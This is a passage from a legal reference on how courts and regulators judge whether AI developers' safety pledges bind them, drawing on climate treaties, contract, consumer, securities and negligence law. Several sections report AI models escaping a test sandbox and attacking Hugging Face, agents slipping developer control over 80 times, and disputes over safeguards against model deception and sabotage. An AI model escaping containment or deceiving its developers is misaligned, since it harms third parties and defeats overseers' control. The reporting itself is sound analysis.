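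Whether a clause requires a result or only reasonable efforts determines what a complainant would have to prove. If a company must "prevent" a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, one successful misuse shows a breach. If it must "take reasonable steps to prevent" this, the complainant has to show which reasonable steps the company failed to take, and the company usually holds that evidence.

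### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025, at the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. The opinion is the fullest recent example of judges assessing treaty clauses one by one. Some governments argued that the content of their national plans was "self-defined" or left to their discretion. Others argued that the second sentence of Article 4.2 did not create a binding duty.

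*Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* points out that scholars had disagreed about that sentence too. Rajamani found binding obligations of conduct in it. Bodansky was more doubtful and thought it did not require any single country to implement or achieve its plan. He argued that governments need only "pursue" measures, and that lawyers had generally not read a similar "aim" in the 1992 climate convention as a duty. He also argued that "Parties" might mean all of them collectively, and that the "objectives" of a plan are vaguer than its content.

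The Court held that both sentences of Article 4.2 bind each country individually, and that "Parties" in the second means all parties. Preparing and submitting a plan is an obligation of result, while carrying it out is an obligation of conduct. A country therefore does not have to guarantee that it will meet its target, but it must make its best efforts, with measures "reasonably capable of achieving" the plan, such as legislation and a system to enforce it.

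The Court accepted that Article 4.2 does not specify what the plans must contain. It read "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive, although the drafters had not written "shall". It also reasoned that the detailed rules on reporting and accounting would be meaningless if governments could put anything they liked in their plans. It concluded that their discretion is limited. Each government must exercise due diligence, meaning the care that the circumstances require, and do its utmost to submit a plan that reflects its highest possible ambition. Together, the plans must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The standard is stringent because the threat is serious, and it varies with a country's past emissions and its means.

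This reading of "will" goes further than the words do, especially if Rajamani is right that the negotiators rejected "shall". But the Court also based its conclusion on customary law, which requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment whatever verbs a treaty contains. The result may therefore not carry over to AI, where states have no comparably settled duty for a court to combine with a weak verb.

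The practical effect may also be smaller than it looks. Because the test applies to all the plans "together", it is hard to show that any one country's plan is too weak. The opinion itself is non-binding, as China Daily noted, although courts tend to follow the Court's reasoning.

The Court held that the sentences in which parties "recognize" or "acknowledge" something about adaptation create no obligations, as Rajamani had written nine years earlier.

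### Willingness and encouragement

A party can discuss an act in detail without undertaking to do it. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879 and has wanted a corridor to the Pacific ever since. In 2013 it asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile had bound itself to negotiate one.

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the Court reviewed decades of encouraging statements that Bolivia could cite. In a 1950 diplomatic note, Chile said it was open to direct negotiations about an outlet to the sea for Bolivia. In 1975, at Charaña, the two presidents "resolved" to continue the dialogue. Later that year Chile said it was willing to discuss exchanging a strip of land for an equal area of Bolivian territory, and it identified the ravine on the strip's southern edge. In 1977 the foreign ministers issued a declaration "committing to do their part" to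 bring the negotiation to a happy end.

The Court ruled for Chile by 12 votes to 3, finding that the statements expressed willingness to negotiate but created no obligation to do so. In its overview of the case, *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)*, the Court added that "with willingness on the part of the Parties, meaningful negotiations could be undertaken", though Bolivia had sued because that willingness was lacking.

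*Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* concludes that the Charaña declarations were a treaty and that Chile did have a duty to negotiate. The 1977 text is the best evidence for this view, because "committing" is stronger than "willing". But the ministers had committed to doing their part in talks that were already under way, not to starting new ones whenever Bolivia asked. A ruling for Bolivia would also have shown governments that it is risky to sound open to compromise.

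The US Supreme Court drew a similar line between encouraging and requiring in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Halderman lived at Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, where residents suffered injuries and abuse. Her lawyers relied on the "bill of rights" section of a 1975 federal statute under which Pennsylvania had accepted federal money. In that section, Congress found that people with developmental disabilities "have a right to appropriate treatment", which "should" be in the setting least restrictive of their liberty.

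Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, held that the section created no enforceable rights. Congress had placed the rights among its "findings" and had not made the money conditional on respecting them. It had set explicit funding conditions elsewhere in the statute, so it knew how to write them. Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million in 1976, far less than the treatment would have cost. Rehnquist reasoned that a state cannot knowingly accept a condition that Congress has not stated clearly. Justice Byron White and two colleagues disagreed, as they thought Congress had meant the rights to be binding.

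The majority's rule is specific to federal grants, but its method is useful for any text. If a document has firm conditions in one place and aspirational language in another, the aspirational language probably imposes no duty, even if it contains the word "right".

### Ranking the qualifiers

A qualifier rarely cancels a duty altogether. Under Article 7.9 of the Paris Agreement, each party "shall, as appropriate," plan for a warmer climate. Rajamani warned that "as appropriate" widens the room for self-serving interpretations. In 2025 the International Court of Justice found that the article does not prescribe specific actions but still imposes a binding duty to plan. The 1992 climate convention also requires governments to take climate change into account "to the extent feasible" in their policies, and to give "full consideration" to the needs of poorer countries. The Court found both duties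 binding, though it accepted that "full consideration" left some discretion.

No court has adopted an official ranking, but a rough one, from tightest to loosest, would look like this.

| Qualifier | What the promisor still has to do |
| --- | --- |
| "best efforts", "all reasonable endeavours" | Take every reasonable step, sometimes at its own expense |
| "reasonable efforts" | Take at least one sensible course of action, and in some American states every reasonable step |
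| "to the extent feasible" | Act, unless it really cannot |
| "as appropriate" | Do something suitable, but choose what |
| "take into account" | Consider the matter, and then decide freely |
| "at its discretion", "if it sees fit" | Little or nothing |

Judges have written most about efforts clauses, which are common in business contracts. In 1972 the Falstaff brewery bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus 50 cents for each barrel sold over the next six years, and promised to use its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". After a new owner took over in 1975, Falstaff cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to about $115,000 and closed distribution centres, and sales collapsed. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court in New York upheld an award of more than $600,000 against Falstaff for breaking its promise.

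Judge Henry Friendly wrote that Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy, but it could not consider only its own profits. He also made it easier for the seller to prove a breach. Once the seller's representative had shown that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's sales, Falstaff had to prove that it could not have done anything significant without financial disaster.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012). The airport had agreed in 2005 to use its "best endeavours" to promote the airline's low-cost services for 15 years. In 2010, while it was losing money, it gave a week's notice that it would no longer accept flights outside its normal opening hours. The court held, by two to one, that the airport had to keep handling early and late flights even if it lost money on them, because a low-cost airline depends on them. Lord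 Justice Moore-Bick added that the contract determines how far a promisor may consider its own finances. Lord Justice Lewison dissented, noting that the agreement did not mention opening hours.

In England, "reasonable endeavours" is a weaker duty than "best endeavours". In a 2007 case between the chemical companies Rhodia and Huntsman, the judge thought a company could probably meet the weaker standard by taking one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" required it to take them all. American courts often refuse to distinguish between such phrases. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court treated "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" alike, as duties to take all reasonable steps.

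The adjective therefore matters less than the goal of the efforts. Falstaff's promise concerned beer sales and Blackpool's concerned an airline's flights, so judges could see what had gone wrong. A clause promising "best efforts to promote responsible AI" gives judges nothing to measure.

Suppose a contract provides that a developer "will use reasonable efforts to share safety test results, as appropriate, with the institute". The developer has to share something at some point, but it would be hard to prove that it had shared too little or too late. Deleting "as appropriate" and adding "within 30 days of each test" would help the institute a great deal, while changing "will" to "shall" would hardly help.

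### When performance is left to the promisor

The weakest clauses in the ranking promise nothing. American lawyers call a promise illusory if its terms leave performance entirely to the person making it. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor agreed not to demand repayment of an overdue debt until he wanted his money, and in return the debtor's wife guaranteed the debt. New York's highest court held that her guarantee was unenforceable because the creditor had promised nothing in exchange, since he could have demanded the money the next day.

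Judges often avoid this result by implying a duty. In 1917 the fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon argued that Otis Wood, who had the exclusive right to sell her endorsements, had never promised to sell any. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found an implied promise to use reasonable efforts, because otherwise the deal would have made no sense for either of them. English judges also limit discretion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer whose contract let it form its own "opinion" about how a sailor had died still had to reach that opinion rationally.

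These rescues depend on the judge wanting to save the bargain, and an unlimited power to rewrite the terms can make a promise unenforceable. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the online terms of Blockbuster, a video rental company, because Blockbuster could change the terms whenever it liked, including for disputes that had already arisen. A safety commitment has the same weakness if the company can revise it at any time without notice. A reader should look for a notice period, a rule that changes apply only to future models, or a requirement that someone outside the company agree to changes.

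### Precision and legal force

One objection to grading clauses this way is that precise wording and legal force are separate, as Bodansky himself points out. A rule can be legally binding even if it is very vague, and exact wording does not make a rule binding. The Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement on climate that governments reached in 2009, uses the verb "shall", but the word creates no duty there.

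The objection is correct, so the status of the instrument has to be settled first. But a low grade still matters in a binding document, and a clause with a high grade lets readers see when a party has failed to meet it, even if the document isn't binding.

A breach of a binding promise can be harder to prove than a missed non-binding target, as two promises about climate finance show. In the Copenhagen Accord, developed countries set themselves the goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. No government could have sued over this goal, but anyone could check whether they met it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported that they first reached the figure in 2022, two years late. Under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, the same countries "shall provide financial resources", with no amount or date. In 2025 the International Court of Justice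 confirmed that this is a legal duty, and said that how much they owe can be judged from factors such as their capacity and the recipients' needs.

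## Step four: can someone enforce the promise by another route?

Even if a safety pledge is not a contract, it can expose a company to a lawsuit or a fine under another law, either by making that law apply or by helping to prove that the company broke it. Someone who merely read a safety framework online usually can't enforce that law, and has to hope that a regulator, an investor or an injured person will.

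| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What the company risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal deception law (US) | Federal Trade Commission | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | An order, then fines for breaking the order |
| State deception law (US) | State attorneys general; often customers who lost money | Much the same | An order and a penalty for each violation |
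| Securities law (US) | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | A false statement important to investors, and usually intent or recklessness | Damages and penalties |
| Frontier AI statutes | State attorney general | A framework the company did not publish or follow, or a false statement about risk | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act's duties on general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
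| Negligence | Someone the company harmed | Lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Damages |
| Antitrust (US) | Federal and state governments; buyers | An agreement between rivals that restrains competition | Triple damages, an order, sometimes prosecution |

### Deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and does not have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer paid for the promise.

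Privacy promises are the closest precedent for AI pledges. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that its default settings would block Google's advertising cookies, then bypassed those settings. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary code for online advertisers. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle. The FTC could demand that much because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception.

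Four days after seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* argued that the FTC could use the same power against them. The article conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies room, but argued that some promises, such as testing for a list of named risks, were already specific enough. It also noted that the FTC considers the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary customer, so careful drafting may not protect a company. But it acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on the theory.

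The article predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the pledges, which now looks optimistic. The agency's best-known AI cases concern what a product can do. In 2024, for example, it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the FTC, because no one else can enforce the relevant law. In December 2025 the agency withdrew its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

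Pledges about catastrophic risk also pose a legal difficulty, because a claim has to matter to customers' decisions. A chatbot maker's tests for biological weapons may not influence people who subscribe for help with email. A hospital or a bank that asked about safety before buying would be a more convincing victim.

States have similar laws and have used them more readily against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state accuses them of misrepresenting ChatGPT and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and other users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

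California's suit is the most relevant to safety pledges because it concerns what OpenAI said about how it tests its models. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the state opened an investigation and served a subpoena, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, it alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

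The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. It also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on any promise. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. OpenAI will probably also argue that its assurances were too general to be false. "We take monitoring seriously" would be hard to disprove, much harder than a statement that a test environment had no route to the internet.

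California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Private customers can sue under the same law only if they lost money or property.

Attorneys general can also pressure a company without suing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack.

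### Securities law and puffery

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money because of it. Companies usually argue that the statement was puffery, and judges have often accepted this defence for codes of conduct.

Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in August 2010 after an investigation into his dealings with a contractor found false expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued, arguing that the company had promoted an ethics code that Hurd was breaking. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the company because a code of conduct describes how a company wants its staff to behave, and publishing one is not a claim that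 everybody follows it.

*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) extended this reasoning to statements about following the law. In 2016 the US government barred Cigna, a health insurer, from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failures in running its plans. Investors pointed to Cigna's earlier statement that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules. The appeals court in New York thought the statement too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

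BP's investors got further because BP had been more specific. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, BP had told investors about a new safety management system for its operations there. The investors alleged that the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as the *Deepwater Horizon*. A federal judge in Houston, Keith Ellison, let them pursue claims based on such statements because anyone could check which rigs the system covered.

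Even so, Ellison refused to let the people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, because their method of calculating losses did not work for all of them. An appeals court agreed in 2015. BP later paid $175 million to settle with investors who had bought after the explosion, but their claims were about how much oil was leaking.

A warning can mislead investors too. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the same appeals court that had ruled for Hewlett-Packard let investors sue over those statements, because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead if it has already happened. The court dismissed claims over Alphabet's broader statements about its commitment to privacy, which it considered puffery. Alphabet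 settled for $350 million. An AI company that warns that its models "could" escape a test environment, when some already have, would risk a similar lawsuit.

The rules become stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable to buyers for any important false statement in the registration statement it files. Buyers do not have to prove intent and usually do not have to prove that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they investigated properly. Companies that are already listed get some legal protection for forecasts and plans, which does not cover a first offering. A sentence like "we test every model for cyber risks before release" therefore carries far more legal risk in a registration statement than on a blog.

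OpenAI is planning such an offering. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, a campaign group, has asked California's attorney general to value the OpenAI non-profit's assets beforehand and to examine how well it keeps the commitments in its memorandum with the state.

In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI. They paid $400,000 between them, though neither case involved safety.

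### Statutes that give published frameworks force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A voluntary policy therefore becomes a legal duty even if no one has accepted an offer or relied on a promise.

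The law's verbs are mandatory, but the company chooses most of the content of its framework. It must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. The company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

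SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly but wrongly believed it was following its framework could still owe a penalty for not following it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Late amendments reduced the cap from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

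The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

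OpenAI has a reasonable defence if the wording really was ambiguous. The weakest part of that defence is the clarification, because OpenAI published it in a report released with the model, and by then it knew which reading it needed. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but it excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the gap. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the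 threshold".

That gap affects only reporting. The duties to follow the framework and to avoid misleading statements apply even if nobody was hurt. The caption of California's November complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, but the state can base an unfair competition claim on a breach of another statute. Customers who lost money might try this too, since California's highest court allowed a similar claim in 2013 based on a federal banking law that gave customers no right to sue. A court could still decide that SB 53 leaves enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

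New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

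### The EU code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to companies whether or not they sign. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

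Article 55 lets a developer of one of the most powerful models use a code of practice to show compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A developer that does not follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. So a signatory that breaks a promise in the code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

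The code is more detailed than the Act. For example, its safety chapter sets deadlines for initial reports of serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would come much closer to requiring a report under this rule than under California's. However, the code's rules are written for models on the EU market, and at least one of the models involved in that attack was unreleased.

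OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 is narrower and lets a state office accept equivalent federal rules in place of California's only for incident reporting.

### Negligence

Someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The developer's pledge can help show what reasonable care required, even if the injured person never read it.

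In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car answering an emergency call hit another car and killed its driver. California's Supreme Court held that the driver's family could show the jury the police department's bulletins on emergency driving, reasoning that an organisation's safety rules show which precautions it considers practical. The rules were only evidence, and the jury could decide that reasonable care required more or less. Plaintiffs could use a company's safety framework against it in the same way.

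Other companies' pledges can also affect whether a developer is liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner responsible for coal barges lost in a 1928 storm off the American east coast, because its two tugs had no working radios to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If most leading developers promise a certain test, a developer that skips it will find it hard to call the test impractical. A developer can still be liable for skipping a test that no other developer has promised.

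Under a related rule, a company that undertakes to protect others can be liable if it does so carelessly. The injured person must show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the company had taken over someone else's duty, or that somebody relied on the protection. Tech Justice Law's June 2026 complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* includes this claim alongside ordinary negligence and product liability. Florida's suit also alleges negligence.

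Negligence claims are harder to win when the harm is purely financial. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A shop that lost sales when an AI agent disabled its payment provider would face the same obstacle.

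Victims also have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. That could be hard if the evidence is in the company's test records, although they can demand those records in a lawsuit.

### Antitrust

Even a pledge too loose to be a contract can create antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court can infer an agreement from how rivals behave.

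The classic example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all of them as addressees and asking them to stop supplying their films to cinemas that charged low prices or showed double features. They largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another, but the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had taken part knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

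On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

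The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons, but they say that companies agreeing to slow down together is an illegal "shortcut". The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States supports them on this point. The society prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

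The subscribers' weaker point is whether there was an agreement. The film distributors changed how they did business, while the AI executives expressed support for an idea. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot proceed on similar behaviour by rivals alone, without alleged facts that suggest an agreement. The subscribers also cite a July 2026 statement by employees of several labs, but it asked governments to act. Companies can generally lobby governments together without breaking antitrust law, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers say they don't object to that. The subscribers would also have to prove that the alleged agreement harmed them, which is hard to do within a week of the essay.

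Amodei anticipated this problem. Huamani reports that Amodei, in his essay, wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Informal support from officials would not be enough. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that only approval in the way Congress had prescribed could protect them. Trump's signature on the September 2026 accord therefore does not exempt it from antitrust law, although shared commitments to audits and internal controls restrict competition much less than an agreement to slow down would.

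### Does liability improve pledges or make them vaguer?

People who favour this kind of liability argue that it makes companies mean what they publish, and that even a modest framework is useful if it is true. If a false statement can lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers will check that the engineers run a test before the company promises it. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks by letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims.

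Critics worry that the safest response for a company is to promise less. The securities cases give this worry some support. Hewlett-Packard and Cigna escaped liability because their statements were vague, while BP had to defend its specific statements in court. SB 53 creates a similar incentive. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed and not lie about it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, KQED reported.

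However, it is hard to blame those retreats on liability. Months before SB 53 passed, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) criticised voluntary frameworks that labs could interpret loosely, including a provision that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival moved ahead without them. Ayobami blamed competition, and a company under that pressure has reason to keep its promises flexible even if nobody can sue.

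Critics are most persuasive about laws that base a company's duties on its own promises. If a company deletes a promise from its framework, SB 53 requires less of it, and the FTC has one less statement to call deceptive. Vague wording protects a company much less under the EU AI Act, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks whatever they have promised. It also offers limited protection in a negligence case, since a jury can decide that reasonable care required a test the company never mentioned.

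According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53. A statutory rule also binds a company's competitors, so it does not put the more careful company at a disadvantage.

Ayobami would go further and have regulators define the risk levels and fix in advance what a company must do at each one. That would remove most of what a company gains from vague drafting. But regulators would have to decide today what counts as a dangerous capability in next year's models, and keep revising their definitions as the models improved.

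## The seven criteria and how to apply them

The seven criteria combine the rules from the last four steps, which come from several bodies of law. The combination and the cut-off points between yes, partly and no were devised for this reference. No court applies the rules as a single test, because a judge applies whichever rule will decide the dispute.

US officials use a shorter checklist. Agencies have to report their international agreements to Congress, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) lists five criteria for recognising one: the identity and intention of the parties, significance, specificity, the presence of at least two parties, and form. An undertaking has to meet all of them except form. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague to qualify. Articles 55 and 56 of the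 UN Charter are about as general, but the same rule treats them as binding because the states that wrote them intended them to be.

The seven criteria include discretion and enforcement, which matter little to an agency deciding what to file but a lot to someone who wants to hold a promisor to its word. The criteria leave out significance and the presence of a second party, because a minor promise can bind and a state can bind itself alone.

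### The questions

In every row of the table, a yes points towards an enforceable duty.

| Criterion | Question | Yes | Partly | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal intent | Did the people who made the text accept legal consequences? | A signed contract, a treaty in force, a statute, or an express statement | No statement either way, and mixed signs | A non-binding clause, or a company's one-sided pledge |
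| Position in the text | Does the promise stand where duties normally go? | An operative clause, or a recital or annex that the main text incorporates | A recital that explains an unclear clause or records an agreed fact | Any other recital, or a separate document such as a press release |
| Duty-bearer | Is it clear who must act? | A named party, or "each party" | No name, but an obvious candidate | No way to tell |
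| Mandatory wording | Do the words require the act? | "shall", "must", "undertakes to"; "will" in a contract | "will" between governments | "should", "aims to", "recognises"; a statement of present policy |
| Definiteness | Could a judge tell whether the promisor did it? | A specific act with a date or trigger | A specific act with no date or amount | A general aim |
| Discretion left to the promisor | Is the promisor tied to the promise? | No qualifier, or a strict one such as "best efforts"; changes need notice or consent | "reasonable efforts", "as appropriate" | "at its discretion", or a power to rewrite or drop the promise at any time |
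| Enforcement route | Can someone take a breach to a body that can order a remedy? | A court, tribunal or regulator, and a way to get the evidence | A right to complain, with an obstacle such as a veto or no access to evidence | Criticism only |

Legal intent is the hardest criterion to judge, partly because the answers to the others bear on it. Santalova reports that Charles Jalloh, a member of the International Law Commission, sees the other elements in the Commission's own test as helping to establish intention, not as separate criteria alongside it. If a text between governments does not state whether it is binding, dated duties assigned to named parties are therefore some evidence that the governments meant to be bound.

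Intent can also differ between signatories. Fife noted that participants sometimes join an agreement later and may not share the intention of those who negotiated it. Intent is therefore worth assessing again for each signatory that joins a declaration late.

Lawyers disagree about what kind of evidence should prevail. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, written for the Organization of American States' legal advisory committee, describes two tests in current use. The intent test depends on what the participants meant. The objective test depends on the subject matter, text and context, whatever else the participants may have said. The tests usually give the same result, but they can differ when a text looks like a treaty and a participant said at the time that it did not want one. Hollis advises governments to choose one test and keep to it instead of switching to whichever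 suits them in a given dispute. Where the evidence conflicts, he recommends weighing all of it together, and the right first answer in such a case is "partly".

The table's entry on present policy is the most open to challenge. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) ranked 710 commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks by strength. It put "must", "will" and plain statements of practice such as "we test" in the strongest category, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". That ranking is sensible for policy documents, where companies use the present tense to describe what they always do. But a court deciding a contract claim may read the same words as mere description, as in *Kleinwort Benson*. The table uses the legal reading because the question is about legal duty.

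For the discretion criterion, a company's power to revise a commitment deserves more attention than the adjectives in it. Zhu traced commitments from one version of a framework to the next and found 306 that had changed in substance. In three quarters of them, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere.

### Why the answers do not add up to a score

Adding up points can rank a pledge that creates no duty above a contract clause that does. Suppose a yes earned two points, a partly one point and a no zero. A company's pledge with a yes on the middle five criteria and a no on legal intent and enforcement would score 10 out of 14. A contract clause with a yes on the first two criteria and a partly on the other five would score 9.

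Scores suit questions other than whether a commitment is binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and a strong chapter on one of these can reasonably offset a weak chapter on another. But the paper takes each framework at face value, so a company could score highly for a document it is free to withdraw.

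Legal intent works more like a threshold test. If a text was clearly not intended to be legally binding, it is neither a treaty nor a contract, however firm its wording. Whether it creates liability under consumer protection law, securities law or negligence is a separate question.

The American checklist also has gates, since an undertaking must meet every criterion except form to qualify. The International Law Commission's test is looser, because officials weigh its elements together. The two approaches are compatible if weighing the elements together determines whether an instrument is binding, and the gates determine whether a given clause in it imposes a duty.

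### The four results and the order of decision

1. Answer the question on legal intent. If it is a no, go to step 4. If it is a partly, look at mandatory wording and definiteness. When both are a yes, carry on as if the instrument were binding, and treat the result as provisional. Otherwise go to step 4.
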